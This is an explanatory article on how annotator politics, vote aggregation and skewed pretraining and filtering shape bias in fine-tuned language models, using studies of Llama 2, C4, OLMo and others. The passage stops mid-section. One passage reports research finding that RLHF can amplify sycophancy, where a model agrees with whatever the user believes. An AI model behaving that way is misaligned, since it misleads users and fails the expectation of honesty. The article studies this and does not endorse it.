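# Annotator ideology and uneven demographic coverage as sources of bias in fine-tuned language models

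## How the people behind the data shape a fine-tuned model

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from examples. Developers train models such as ChatGPT and Claude to be assistants in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, people or other models supply example answers and judge the model's own attempts, until it responds to requests as an assistant should.

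Human choices affect both phases of training. Women and men, religious majorities and minorities, and graduates and early school leavers do not appear equally often in the text, either as writers or as subjects. The annotators who judge answers, also called labellers, raters or crowdworkers, bring their own views on politics, religion and manners. Either source can lead the finished model to repeat stereotypes, serve some users worse than others, or show a slant, meaning a consistent lean towards one side on contested questions, whether or not that side is wrong. It is hard to tell how much comes from the text and how much from the annotators, because training multiplies the two influences together.

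### From raw text to an assistant

A base model, which has only been pretrained, makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in text. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next piece of text, but developers usually score it only on the answer, not on the user's request. Whoever writes the example answers therefore sets the tone, chooses the facts and decides when to refuse.

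Later assistants built on the training method of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned a pretrained model in three steps. The contractors first wrote example answers for a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. Records of which answer an annotator judged better are called preference data. The researchers used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the last step, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

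In that last step, the reward model replaces the annotators, on prompts they have never seen. A habit of judgement in their rankings can therefore spread well beyond the topics where they showed it.

Fine-tuning recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that used about a million SFT examples, mostly from other language models, and about a million preference pairs. It ended with training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. He reports that models now write most SFT answers, while the leading companies still guard human preference data as a competitive asset. The human share of the work has therefore shrunk more for SFT answers than for preference data. A model that writes or ranks answers also learned its habits in training, so the question becomes how people influenced that model.

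### Who writes, who is written about, who judges

"Demographic coverage" can mean how well a group is represented among the people who wrote the text, the people it describes, or the annotators. A collection may hold thousands of pages about a religious minority and almost none by its members. A model trained on it could learn many associations with that minority but little of the vocabulary and reasoning that its members use among themselves. Recruiting annotators from the minority would leave the collection unchanged but would change which of the model's answers score highly, provided that the model produces answers worth choosing between.

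A pool of annotators can match the census on age, gender and ethnicity and still lean politically to one side, for example if the young people who take online piecework have different politics from those who do not.

The developer's guidelines, its written instructions on how annotators should judge answers, also shape the model. An annotator may mark an answer down because it offends her or because the guidelines tell her to, and the stored record looks the same in both cases. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, compares how OpenAI and Anthropic selected and instructed annotators in 2022. OpenAI's researchers screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements, wrote the labelling instructions, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves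 and did not filter them for agreement. A slant in the OpenAI data could therefore well be the researchers' own, while one in the Anthropic data more likely comes from the crowdworkers' values.

The contrast is less clean than this makes it sound. Coyne notes that Anthropic also kept a channel for discussing hard cases with its workers, and that OpenAI's instruction to check whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left annotators to guess whose standard applied. Whether professional crowdworkers follow the instructions or what Lambert calls "their innate values" is on his list of open questions. (What part annotators ought to play is a further dispute, about legitimacy more than about mechanism.)

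Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the annotators' preferences and their own, and implicitly to those of the customers whose prompts they used. These customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Their prompts largely determined which subjects came up for judgement, although the customers did not rank the answers themselves.

### From preferences to probabilities

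Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer X to answer Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Inverting the formula gives the gap implied by an observed preference rate P, r(X) − r(Y) = ln(P / (1 − P)). Training a reward model means adjusting it until its scores assign high probability to the choices the annotators made.

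The formula uses a single scale of quality for everybody and treats disagreement as noise. Real datasets fit that assumption badly. They pool anonymous annotators whose tastes, values and expertise differ widely, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, shows about the scores fitted to such data. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give every answer its own score, the scores rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

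Comparisons between answers do not record how strongly annotators prefer one to the other. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator gives one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly into two firm camps.

The second formula describes the model that comes out of training. RLHF seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered this stage. The penalty keeps the assistant from collapsing into whatever odd text happens to score well. In the ideal case, where training finds the exact optimum, the probability of an answer y to a given prompt is

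tuned(y) = start(y) × e^(β · r(y)) / Z

Here start(y) is the probability of y under the starting model, β is the weight on the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Halpern and colleagues write the formula this way. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attach β to the penalty instead, so the weight on the reward is 1/β, but the two versions are equivalent.

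The tuned model is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. The starting model is usually the base model after SFT, so the pretraining text and the example answers affect the result through start(y), while the annotators' judgements affect it through r(y). Because the two factors multiply, neither determines the outcome alone. An answer that the starting model almost never gives remains rare unless the reward strongly favours it, and one that it gives constantly can persist despite a fairly low reward.

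*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that optimization can amplify a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes without creating it, and that the source must be the learned reward, which reflects what raters favoured. This reasoning applies to changes between the starting model and the tuned one, but a slant the starting model already had can appear in the tuned model even if the reward does not favour it.

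The starting model also influences the reward, though less obviously. It usually generates the answers that annotators compare, and Halpern and colleagues report that the standard method of fitting a reward model to these comparisons is sensitive to near-duplicates. If ten answers paraphrase one opinion and only one expresses a rival opinion, the repetition alone can shift the scores, even when nobody's preferences have changed. Developers also commonly build the reward model from a language model, which may add its own biases.

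Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same ideal result without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the second formula for the reward, which becomes the logarithm of tuned(y)/start(y), divided by the reward weight, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels because the formula depends only on differences in reward. The resulting rule trains the assistant directly on preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and adjusts most where the current ordering is wrong. The annotators' choices still shape the result through the same two formulas.

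### A pool of seventy and thirty

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a prompt raises a contested political question and the model can give answer X or answer Y. Annotators in group A, who make up 70% of the total, prefer X with probability 0.8, and those in group B, the other 30%, prefer it with probability 0.3. The pooled preference for X is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the reward weight is 3, the odds of X after training are e^(3 × 0.62), or about 6.4 to 1, so the tuned model produces X about 86% of the time.

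| Annotators (invented) | Preference for X in the data | Reward gap | X in the tuned model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from group A | 0.80 | 1.39 | 98% |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 86% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 65% |
| All from group B | 0.30 | −0.85 | 7% |
| 70% A, 30% B, majority vote of three | 0.72 | 0.94 | 94% |

Each group's preferences are the same in the second and third rows of the example. Only recruitment differs, and moving from a 70/30 pool to an even one lowers the share of answers giving X from 86% to 65%. The reward weight matters too. At a weight of 1, the model tuned on the 70/30 pool would give X 65% of the time, matching the pool's preference. At a weight of 3, it exaggerates that preference, and members of group B, who would choose Y 70% of the time, see it in about 14% of answers.

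The last row concerns aggregation, the rule that turns several judgements of one item into a training signal. Suppose three annotators, drawn at random from the 70/30 pool, judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. X wins if two or three of them choose it, which has probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 0.72. The vote increases the majority's lead before training starts, and the reward weight then increases it again, bringing X's share to 94%. Halpern and colleagues find that many prominent systems take majority votes of this kind and discard the split as noise. InstructGPT mostly did not, because Ouyang and colleagues saved money by having most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Experiments have measured the effect of aggregation by varying the rule on real ratings.

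A different starting model changes the result just as easily. If the model gives X 10% of the time before fine-tuning, the 70/30 pool raises that to only about 42%. If it starts at 78%, a balanced pool raises it to 86%, the same result the 70/30 pool produces when the model starts at 50%. An auditor who sees only the finished model's answers could not tell these last two cases apart.

Actual training involves more than two answers to one prompt. A reward model scores every answer to every prompt with the same parameters, so fitting one comparison affects how well the model fits the others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that, in simple reward models of this sort, the fitted scores can rank an answer that every annotator preferred below the alternative. The formulas are a fair guide to the direction in which annotators push a model, but a poor guide to how far they push it.

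### What it takes to blame the annotators

If a model and its annotators both lean left, the annotators may have caused the model's lean, but left-leaning pretraining text or guidelines could also have produced it. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version helps isolate the effect of fine-tuning, since both share the same pretraining text. But it doesn't separate the effects of the SFT answers, the guidelines, the choice of prompts and the annotators' values.

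To support a causal claim about annotators, researchers must have two pools of annotators judge the same answers to the same prompts under the same guidelines, so that only the annotators differ. If the claim is about the finished model, they must also train a model on each pool's judgments, using the same starting model, aggregation rule and reward weight, and compare how the resulting models behave.

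Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why prompts have to match across annotators. They treat a prompt with its two answers as the treatment in an experiment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. Their gold standard is to assign these items at random across a representative population. Many datasets depart from it because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether such answers scored well because of the topic or because of who was judging. The same problem could arise with political questions if conservatives and progressives ask the model about different subjects.

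Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured this failure using a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so each kind of prompt was always paired with the same aim. They used synthetic labels for the missing combinations to build six training sets, ranging from complete pairing to complete mixing, and trained three designs of reward model on each. Under complete pairing, all three designs did well on familiar combinations but fell to just under 55% accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where chance is 50%. Mixing the training data helped every design. The one designed to ignore the kind of prompt did best, especially where prompt and aim were still strongly linked. The test was favourable because the researchers gave each model the aim behind each judgement, which real preference data seldom records.

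Researchers can randomize which annotator sees which pair of answers, but not which annotators are conservative. Annotator pools that differ in politics also tend to differ in age, education and religion. Swapping one pool for another while keeping the rest of the training the same therefore shows the combined effect of these differences. Isolating the effect of politics requires a further comparison among annotators who are otherwise alike. Even a carefully measured gap between two groups' labels doesn't establish that the model's answers will differ. The gap can shrink or disappear when the labels are aggregated or the reward model is fitted, and the starting model's existing tendencies can also outweigh it.

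## Whose text goes into pretraining: gender, ethnicity, religion and education

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers seldom know who wrote it. They can count how often the text mentions each group, and researchers can test whose writing gets through the filters that clean the text before training.

### Counting identity terms in Llama 2's text

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of the same name, counts how many documents in the English part of the pretraining text contain particular pronouns and identity terms. About 75% of documents contained at least one pronoun from the report's lists, which covered "she", "he" and "they" with their variants. Of those documents, 50.73% contained a "he" pronoun and 28.45% a "she" pronoun, or about 38% and 21% of all documents. "He" pronouns appeared in nearly 1.8 times as many documents as "she" pronouns.

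For other groups, the researchers sorted terms from HolisticBias, a published list of words that describe people, into five categories. The table leaves out the fifth category, sexual orientation. Each percentage is the share of documents containing a term, among those that mention anything in its category.

| Category (share of all documents) | Five most frequent terms (share of documents in the category) |
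|---|---|
| Gender and sex (5.91%) | female 50.0%, male 39.1%, feminine 5.4%, transgender 4.2%, masculine 3.1% |
| Nationality (14.83%) | American 69.4%, Indian 16.5%, Chinese 16.3%, Korean 5.1%, Mexican 4.9% |
| Race and ethnicity (19.51%) | European 20.7%, African 11.5%, Asian 7.4%, Latin 6.2%, Indigenous 3.7% |
| Religion (7.93%) | Christian 33.2%, religious 28.8%, spiritual 20.6%, Catholic 15.4%, Jewish 13.0% |

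"Christian" appeared in about 2.6% of all documents. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist term reached the top five, so any such term on the list appeared in at most about 1%. Meta's researchers saw a Western skew in nationality, ethnicity and religion.

The ethnicity row is the least informative. Its ranking excludes "white" and "black" because both are also colour words, which removes the everyday names of two groups central to American arguments about race. The five remaining terms account for at most half of the documents in the category. The rest must have been included because of another term, quite possibly "white" or "black".

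These counts cover the people written about, not the writers. A high count does not imply favourable treatment, since reporters may often mention a group in connection with crime or war. In the gender figures, "female" is more common than "male" even though "he" is far more common than "she". The report suggests that writers tend to label whatever they regard as the exception, as in "female doctor", so a high count can be a sign of unequal treatment. Some terms are also ambiguous, since "Latin" can refer to a language and "European" can describe a market or a football cup.

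The report suggests that a model trained on this text may learn less about contexts with "she" and so produce "he" more often, but it does not test this. Meta chose not to filter the text any further, partly to keep the models useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and partly to avoid the "accidental demographic erasure" that heavy filtering sometimes causes.

### What filters remove

Filters discard a large part of the web before training. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering for RefinedWeb, a web corpus for the Falcon models, removed about half of all documents for not being in English and then 24% of the remainder for low quality. Small differences in how a filter scores different people's writing can therefore have a sizable effect on whose text is kept.

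*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence for the worry about erasure. It examines the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which was built from one month's snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of the filters used to build C4 deleted every document that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. This filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

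Dodge and colleagues could not identify the writers, so they measured dialect. They assigned each document to the most probable of four varieties of English, using a model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Much of the deleted text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, clusters of mainly sexual material made up 31%, and other clusters dealt with medicine, law and politics.

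In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents counted as White-aligned English, 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% as African American English. The blocklist explains only a little of this imbalance. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same classifier in *Data Caricatures* and put African American English at only 0.11% of documents even before the blocklist was applied.

Deas and colleagues also found that the classifier makes many mistakes on web text. They asked three native speakers to check 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. The speakers found features of African American English in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50 to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23.0% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% removal rate may partly reflect junk pages rather than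 people's writing. However, a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he at home", found every feature less common after blocklist filtering. This supports the direction of Dodge's result, though not necessarily its exact size.

A blocklist checks for single words, whereas a quality filter scores a whole document by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They then linked the schools to census data on their surroundings.

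Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. In a regression on 968 schools, the average score rose by one percentage point for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree. Doubling local home values had about the same effect, as did a 14-point drop in the rural share of the county's population. Each effect is modest, but wealth, education and city life tend to go together. The coefficients imply a gap of about 13 points between a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and one in a fully rural county where 15% do and homes cost an eighth as much.

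Subject matter had a bigger influence on the scores. Among the opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. The school and neighbourhood variables together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The scores were also a poor guide to reliability, as Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. For the school articles, they measured the education of the writers' neighbours rather than that of the writers, who were all pupils.

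Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, identified writers' characteristics more directly, using what website owners wrote about themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted each owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other social role. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. For the filters that give scores, they simulated strict filtering, which keeps roughly the top tenth of pages, and lenient filtering, which drops roughly the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in the top tenth and about 10% in the bottom tenth.

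A copy of GPT-3's quality filter placed 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. A filter trained only on Wikipedia placed 26% of pages about research and universities in the top tenth and 22% of pages about cleaning services in the bottom tenth. Across five quality filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Lucy and colleagues concluded that quality filters select partly by topic, which disadvantages people whose work concerns topics the filters score low.

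Geography mattered most in the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these filters misclassified foreign names as foreign text, and others gave lower scores to pages that mixed English with another language. Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. They found no significant link with a country's economic output. They left race and gender out of the study because few people state either on an "about" page and guessing would introduce errors.

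### Newer open corpora

African American English is just as scarce in collections that came after C4 and GPT-3's filter. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open corpora. They classified 0.12% of documents as African American English in the first version of Dolma, the pretraining text of the open OLMo models, and 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb, a very large web corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with high educational value, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. The share was therefore roughly thirty times smaller in the pages selected for educational content, though the classifier used to measure it is error-prone.

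The researchers then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal samples of African American and White-aligned English from one web collection. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower scores. In a second test, most filters scored transcripts of everyday African American speech above tweets and song lyrics in the dialect. But such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

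Native speakers also assessed the surviving text. They thought that 51% of the C4 documents in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to be machine-generated, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model could learn a caricature of the dialect from such pages, and adding more of them would reinforce that caricature. The speakers judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but their agreement on this question was no better than chance, so that figure deserves little weight.

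These counts predate two open corpora, the Common Pile and Dolma 3, which was used to train OLMo 3. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a later audit, used web addresses to assign pages in FineWeb and its multilingual companion to regions, then sorted the pages by cultural topic. Every combination of region and topic it checked had some text, but the amount varied more than a hundredfold between regions. No benchmark covered 21% of the combinations, so a model could perform badly on them without anyone noticing.

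### From the text to the model's answers

The best-documented link between an imbalance in pretraining text and a model's behaviour concerns gender and work. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled Dolma documents that mention any of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences about each. Female words were more common than male words for only 28 occupations. They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million passages about the same occupations, and kept those that used words of only one gender.

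Their measure of stereotyping is the average distance from an even split between men and women. Dolma scored 0.25, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25. The base model scored 0.35, or 85 to 15, so it exaggerated the imbalance in its pretraining text. The score fell to 0.21 after SFT, then rose to 0.25 after DPO. However, the measure ignores direction, and by then the model over-represented women in most occupations, though men still had a relatively larger share in manual trades.

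The fine-tuning data could plausibly explain the change. Gendered words in the SFT examples were 61% male, a smaller skew than in Dolma, and the preferred answers in the preference data were less male-skewed than the rejected ones. However, the base model completed sentences while the tuned models answered questions, and this difference alone could account for some of the change.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found much less change during fine-tuning. They tested saved versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia, another open model family, on sentence pairs that differ in one description, such as whether Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining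 and then changed little, including during SFT and DPO.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to sentences written by others, while Thaler and colleagues examined the text a model generates. Fine-tuning could well change an assistant's usual answers about nurses and engineers while leaving the underlying associations mostly intact. The two studies also tested different models and different kinds of bias.

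To connect the scores to the text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two words attract each other:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

The value is zero if the words occur independently and positive if they appear together more often than chance predicts. For every test pair, the researchers compared how strongly the group's name was associated with the stereotyped word and with the alternative in samples of the model's pretraining text. When the association with the stereotyped word was stronger, the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent in untrained models and appeared within the first 2,000 training steps, as the models were also becoming competent at predicting text. Yahia and colleagues infer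 that models learn stereotypes the same way they learn language, from words that often occur together.

Dodge and colleagues found a similar match for two ethnic groups. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model pretrained on C4, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. None contained enough information to answer. Among 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were some of the most favourable for "Jewish" and some of the least favourable for "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The researchers stressed that they had not shown a causal link. The model had also been fine-tuned for question answering, which could have added its own bias.

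### Changing the text and retraining

A correlation between text and model could arise because both reflect some third feature of the corpus. A more direct test is to change the text, train again and compare the results. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training text in its original order along with saved versions of the model. The researchers could therefore return to an early point in pretraining, edit the next batch of documents and rerun that part of the training.

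The researchers gave the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," and asked which person the pronoun meant. They considered the model biased if it answered more accurately when the pronoun fit the stereotype of the profession. For each profession that showed this bias, they found every document in the batch that mentioned the profession and changed its stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. The gap in accuracy shrank in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. An earlier experiment on Pythia, which swapped pronouns late in pretraining, had also reduced gender bias.

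This is good evidence that the pronouns around a profession help cause the bias. It doesn't show how large or lasting the effect would be in a finished model, because the edits came very early in pretraining and covered only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. Word pairings also don't explain everything a model learns. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that named both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the targeted facts but still did far better than a simple guessing rule. Swapping pronouns changes whom the text describes but doesn't add any text written by women.

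Rebalancing whole sources gives less predictable results. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of about a billion parameters whose developers had varied only the pretraining text. Leaving Reddit out of Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores up on one and down on the other. The stereotype score on one benchmark was 60.97% for Dolma alone and 61.92% for another web corpus alone, but 63.49% for a mixture of the two that was one-quarter Dolma. A strict quality filter raised the score on the other benchmark by 3.70 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points in another.

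Part of this may be chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On the benchmark used for the mixtures, the ten models' overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, compared with a spread of about 2.5 points across all the mixtures. Scores for single types of bias varied far more. On stereotypes about physical appearance, the ten models differed by up to 19 points. With only one model per mixture, the comparison can't reliably separate the effect of a source from random variation between runs.

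### Religion and education

Researchers have studied religion much less than gender, and mostly through Christian and Muslim examples. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Abid, Farooqi and Zou on anti-Muslim bias, which found that GPT-3 often produced stereotypes when a prompt mentioned a minority group. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) audited six systems in English and three other languages, using Reddit posts. Religion had a higher pooled stereotype score than gender or race for every system in every language. That ranking may not hold generally, since the audit's religion comparison covered only Christians and Muslims, and the order depends on which attributes the researchers chose to test.

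Neither result traces the bias back to religious text. Yahia and colleagues do vary the text, and on one benchmark the religion score rose whichever source they removed from Dolma. But all these comparisons use the same baseline model, so an unusually low score for that model would produce the same pattern. Lucy and colleagues found that an English-language filter put 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 31% of pages by Catholics in its top tenth. Their main rankings of the most and least affected roles include no Muslim, Hindu or Jewish roles, so the rankings don't show how filtering affects those writers' pages.

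Education has received even less attention. Meta's five categories omit it. As a proxy, Gururangan and colleagues used the degrees held by people living near a school, and Lucy and colleagues used occupation, which is only loosely tied to schooling. Both studies examined only the filter, and neither trained a model to see whether losing the text it removes makes an assistant worse at understanding people with little formal education, or more dismissive of them. An experiment could test this by training one model on web text and another on the same text after quality filtering, then giving both the same requests as written by people with different amounts of schooling.

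## The left-right balance of the OLMo 3 training data

Political slant is harder to measure than pronoun use because a document can argue for a policy without using any particular word. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents in large samples of training text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Their 2026 revision covers the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data for every stage of training. It also covers the open models Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining text does not overlap with OLMo 3's or with each other's.

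### Sorting documents into left, right and neutral

OLMo 3's pretraining used 90% of its computation on Dolma 3, a broad collection of mostly web text, and the rest on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection. Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 documents at random from Dolma 3 and 200,000 each from Dolmino 3, RefinedWeb (Falcon 2's text), the Pile (Pythia's text) and OLMo 3's SFT data. They used all of the DPO data, about 255,000 examples. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded non-English documents, so politics makes up a smaller share of the full training data than of their samples.

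Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on its language, the policies it favoured and what it left out. Their instructions gave "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, and described the two sides in terms of American Democrats and Republicans. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as leaning to that side. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used. The neutral label included both non-political documents, such as recipes, and balanced political ones, such as an even-handed report on an election.

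The pair found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated. Its "left" labels were correct 83% of the time and its "right" labels 80%. It found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones among 145 documents from Dolma with a known lean. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning text in both tests, so the true imbalance could be larger than measured.

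Errors on neutral text are a bigger concern. In the news test, the pair assigned a side to 14% of the neutral articles. The rate on ordinary web pages must be far lower, since the pair assigned a side to only 6% of Dolma 3 documents. But even a 1% error rate on neutral documents would account for about a sixth of the documents the pair flagged in Dolma 3, and more than a third of those in the SFT data, where politics is rarer. The Dolma test could not reveal such errors because it contained no neutral documents, and neither test used conversations with an assistant.

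Ceron and colleagues checked this result by counting documents from 94 popular US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%, and the gap in RefinedWeb was similar. This supports the direction of the result, though 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning. The paper is also unclear about whether the count covers all documents or only those the classifier had flagged. If it covers only flagged documents, the check would not be independent of the classifier.

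### More skewed but less political

| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left and right together | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 6.0% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 4.9% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 4.5% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
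| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 6.2% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 2.6% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 2.3% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six collections. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents lean left or right, compared with about 2.5% of the fine-tuning documents. The intervals account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes, so they understate the uncertainty in the two fine-tuning ratios.

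The SFT mix has a smaller share of political content than Dolma 3 but is more one-sided, because the right-leaning share falls by about five sixths and the left-leaning share by only about two fifths. OLMo 2's data followed the same pattern, with a left-to-right ratio of about 2.8 in its main pretraining collection and 11.8 in its SFT data.

Subject matter is a plausible explanation. In the pretraining text, right-leaning documents often concern taxation, markets, gun laws, Christianity or abortion law. Much of this is presumably news and opinion writing, which is rare in a set of example answers. In the SFT mix, the most typical words of several political topics are "stereotypes", "inclusive", "respectful" and "harmful". These topics could well come from examples that teach the model to decline demeaning requests politely. Since the classifier's instructions listed "social justice" as a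 left-leaning cause, the classifier could label a polite refusal to mock a minority as left-leaning even if its writer had no political aim.

The documents' positions on eight policy issues show the same pattern. In the SFT data, 58% of positions concern what Ceron and colleagues call "liberal society" (civil rights, minority protections and gender equality), compared with 28% in Dolma. On this issue, 1,466 SFT documents are in favour and 43 are against. The table of counts uses the names of OLMo 2's collections, so these figures may describe the older data. The fine-tuning data is therefore one-sided mainly on equality and respect, and much less of it concerns taxes or trade.

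### Who wrote the fine-tuning data

Human annotators could have caused this skew directly only by writing the answers or choosing between them. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows that they mostly did neither.

The SFT mix has about 2.15 million examples. Many of the prompts came from people, including some 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but the developers replaced answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For much of the training on software tools, OpenAI models wrote whole exchanges, including the user's side. The sources most likely to contain human-written answers are OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote; the multilingual Aya collection; and FLAN, which recasts older academic datasets as instructions. Together they supply about 9% of the prompts. OpenAssistant, the closest of the three to ordinary conversation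 in English, supplies only a third of one per cent.

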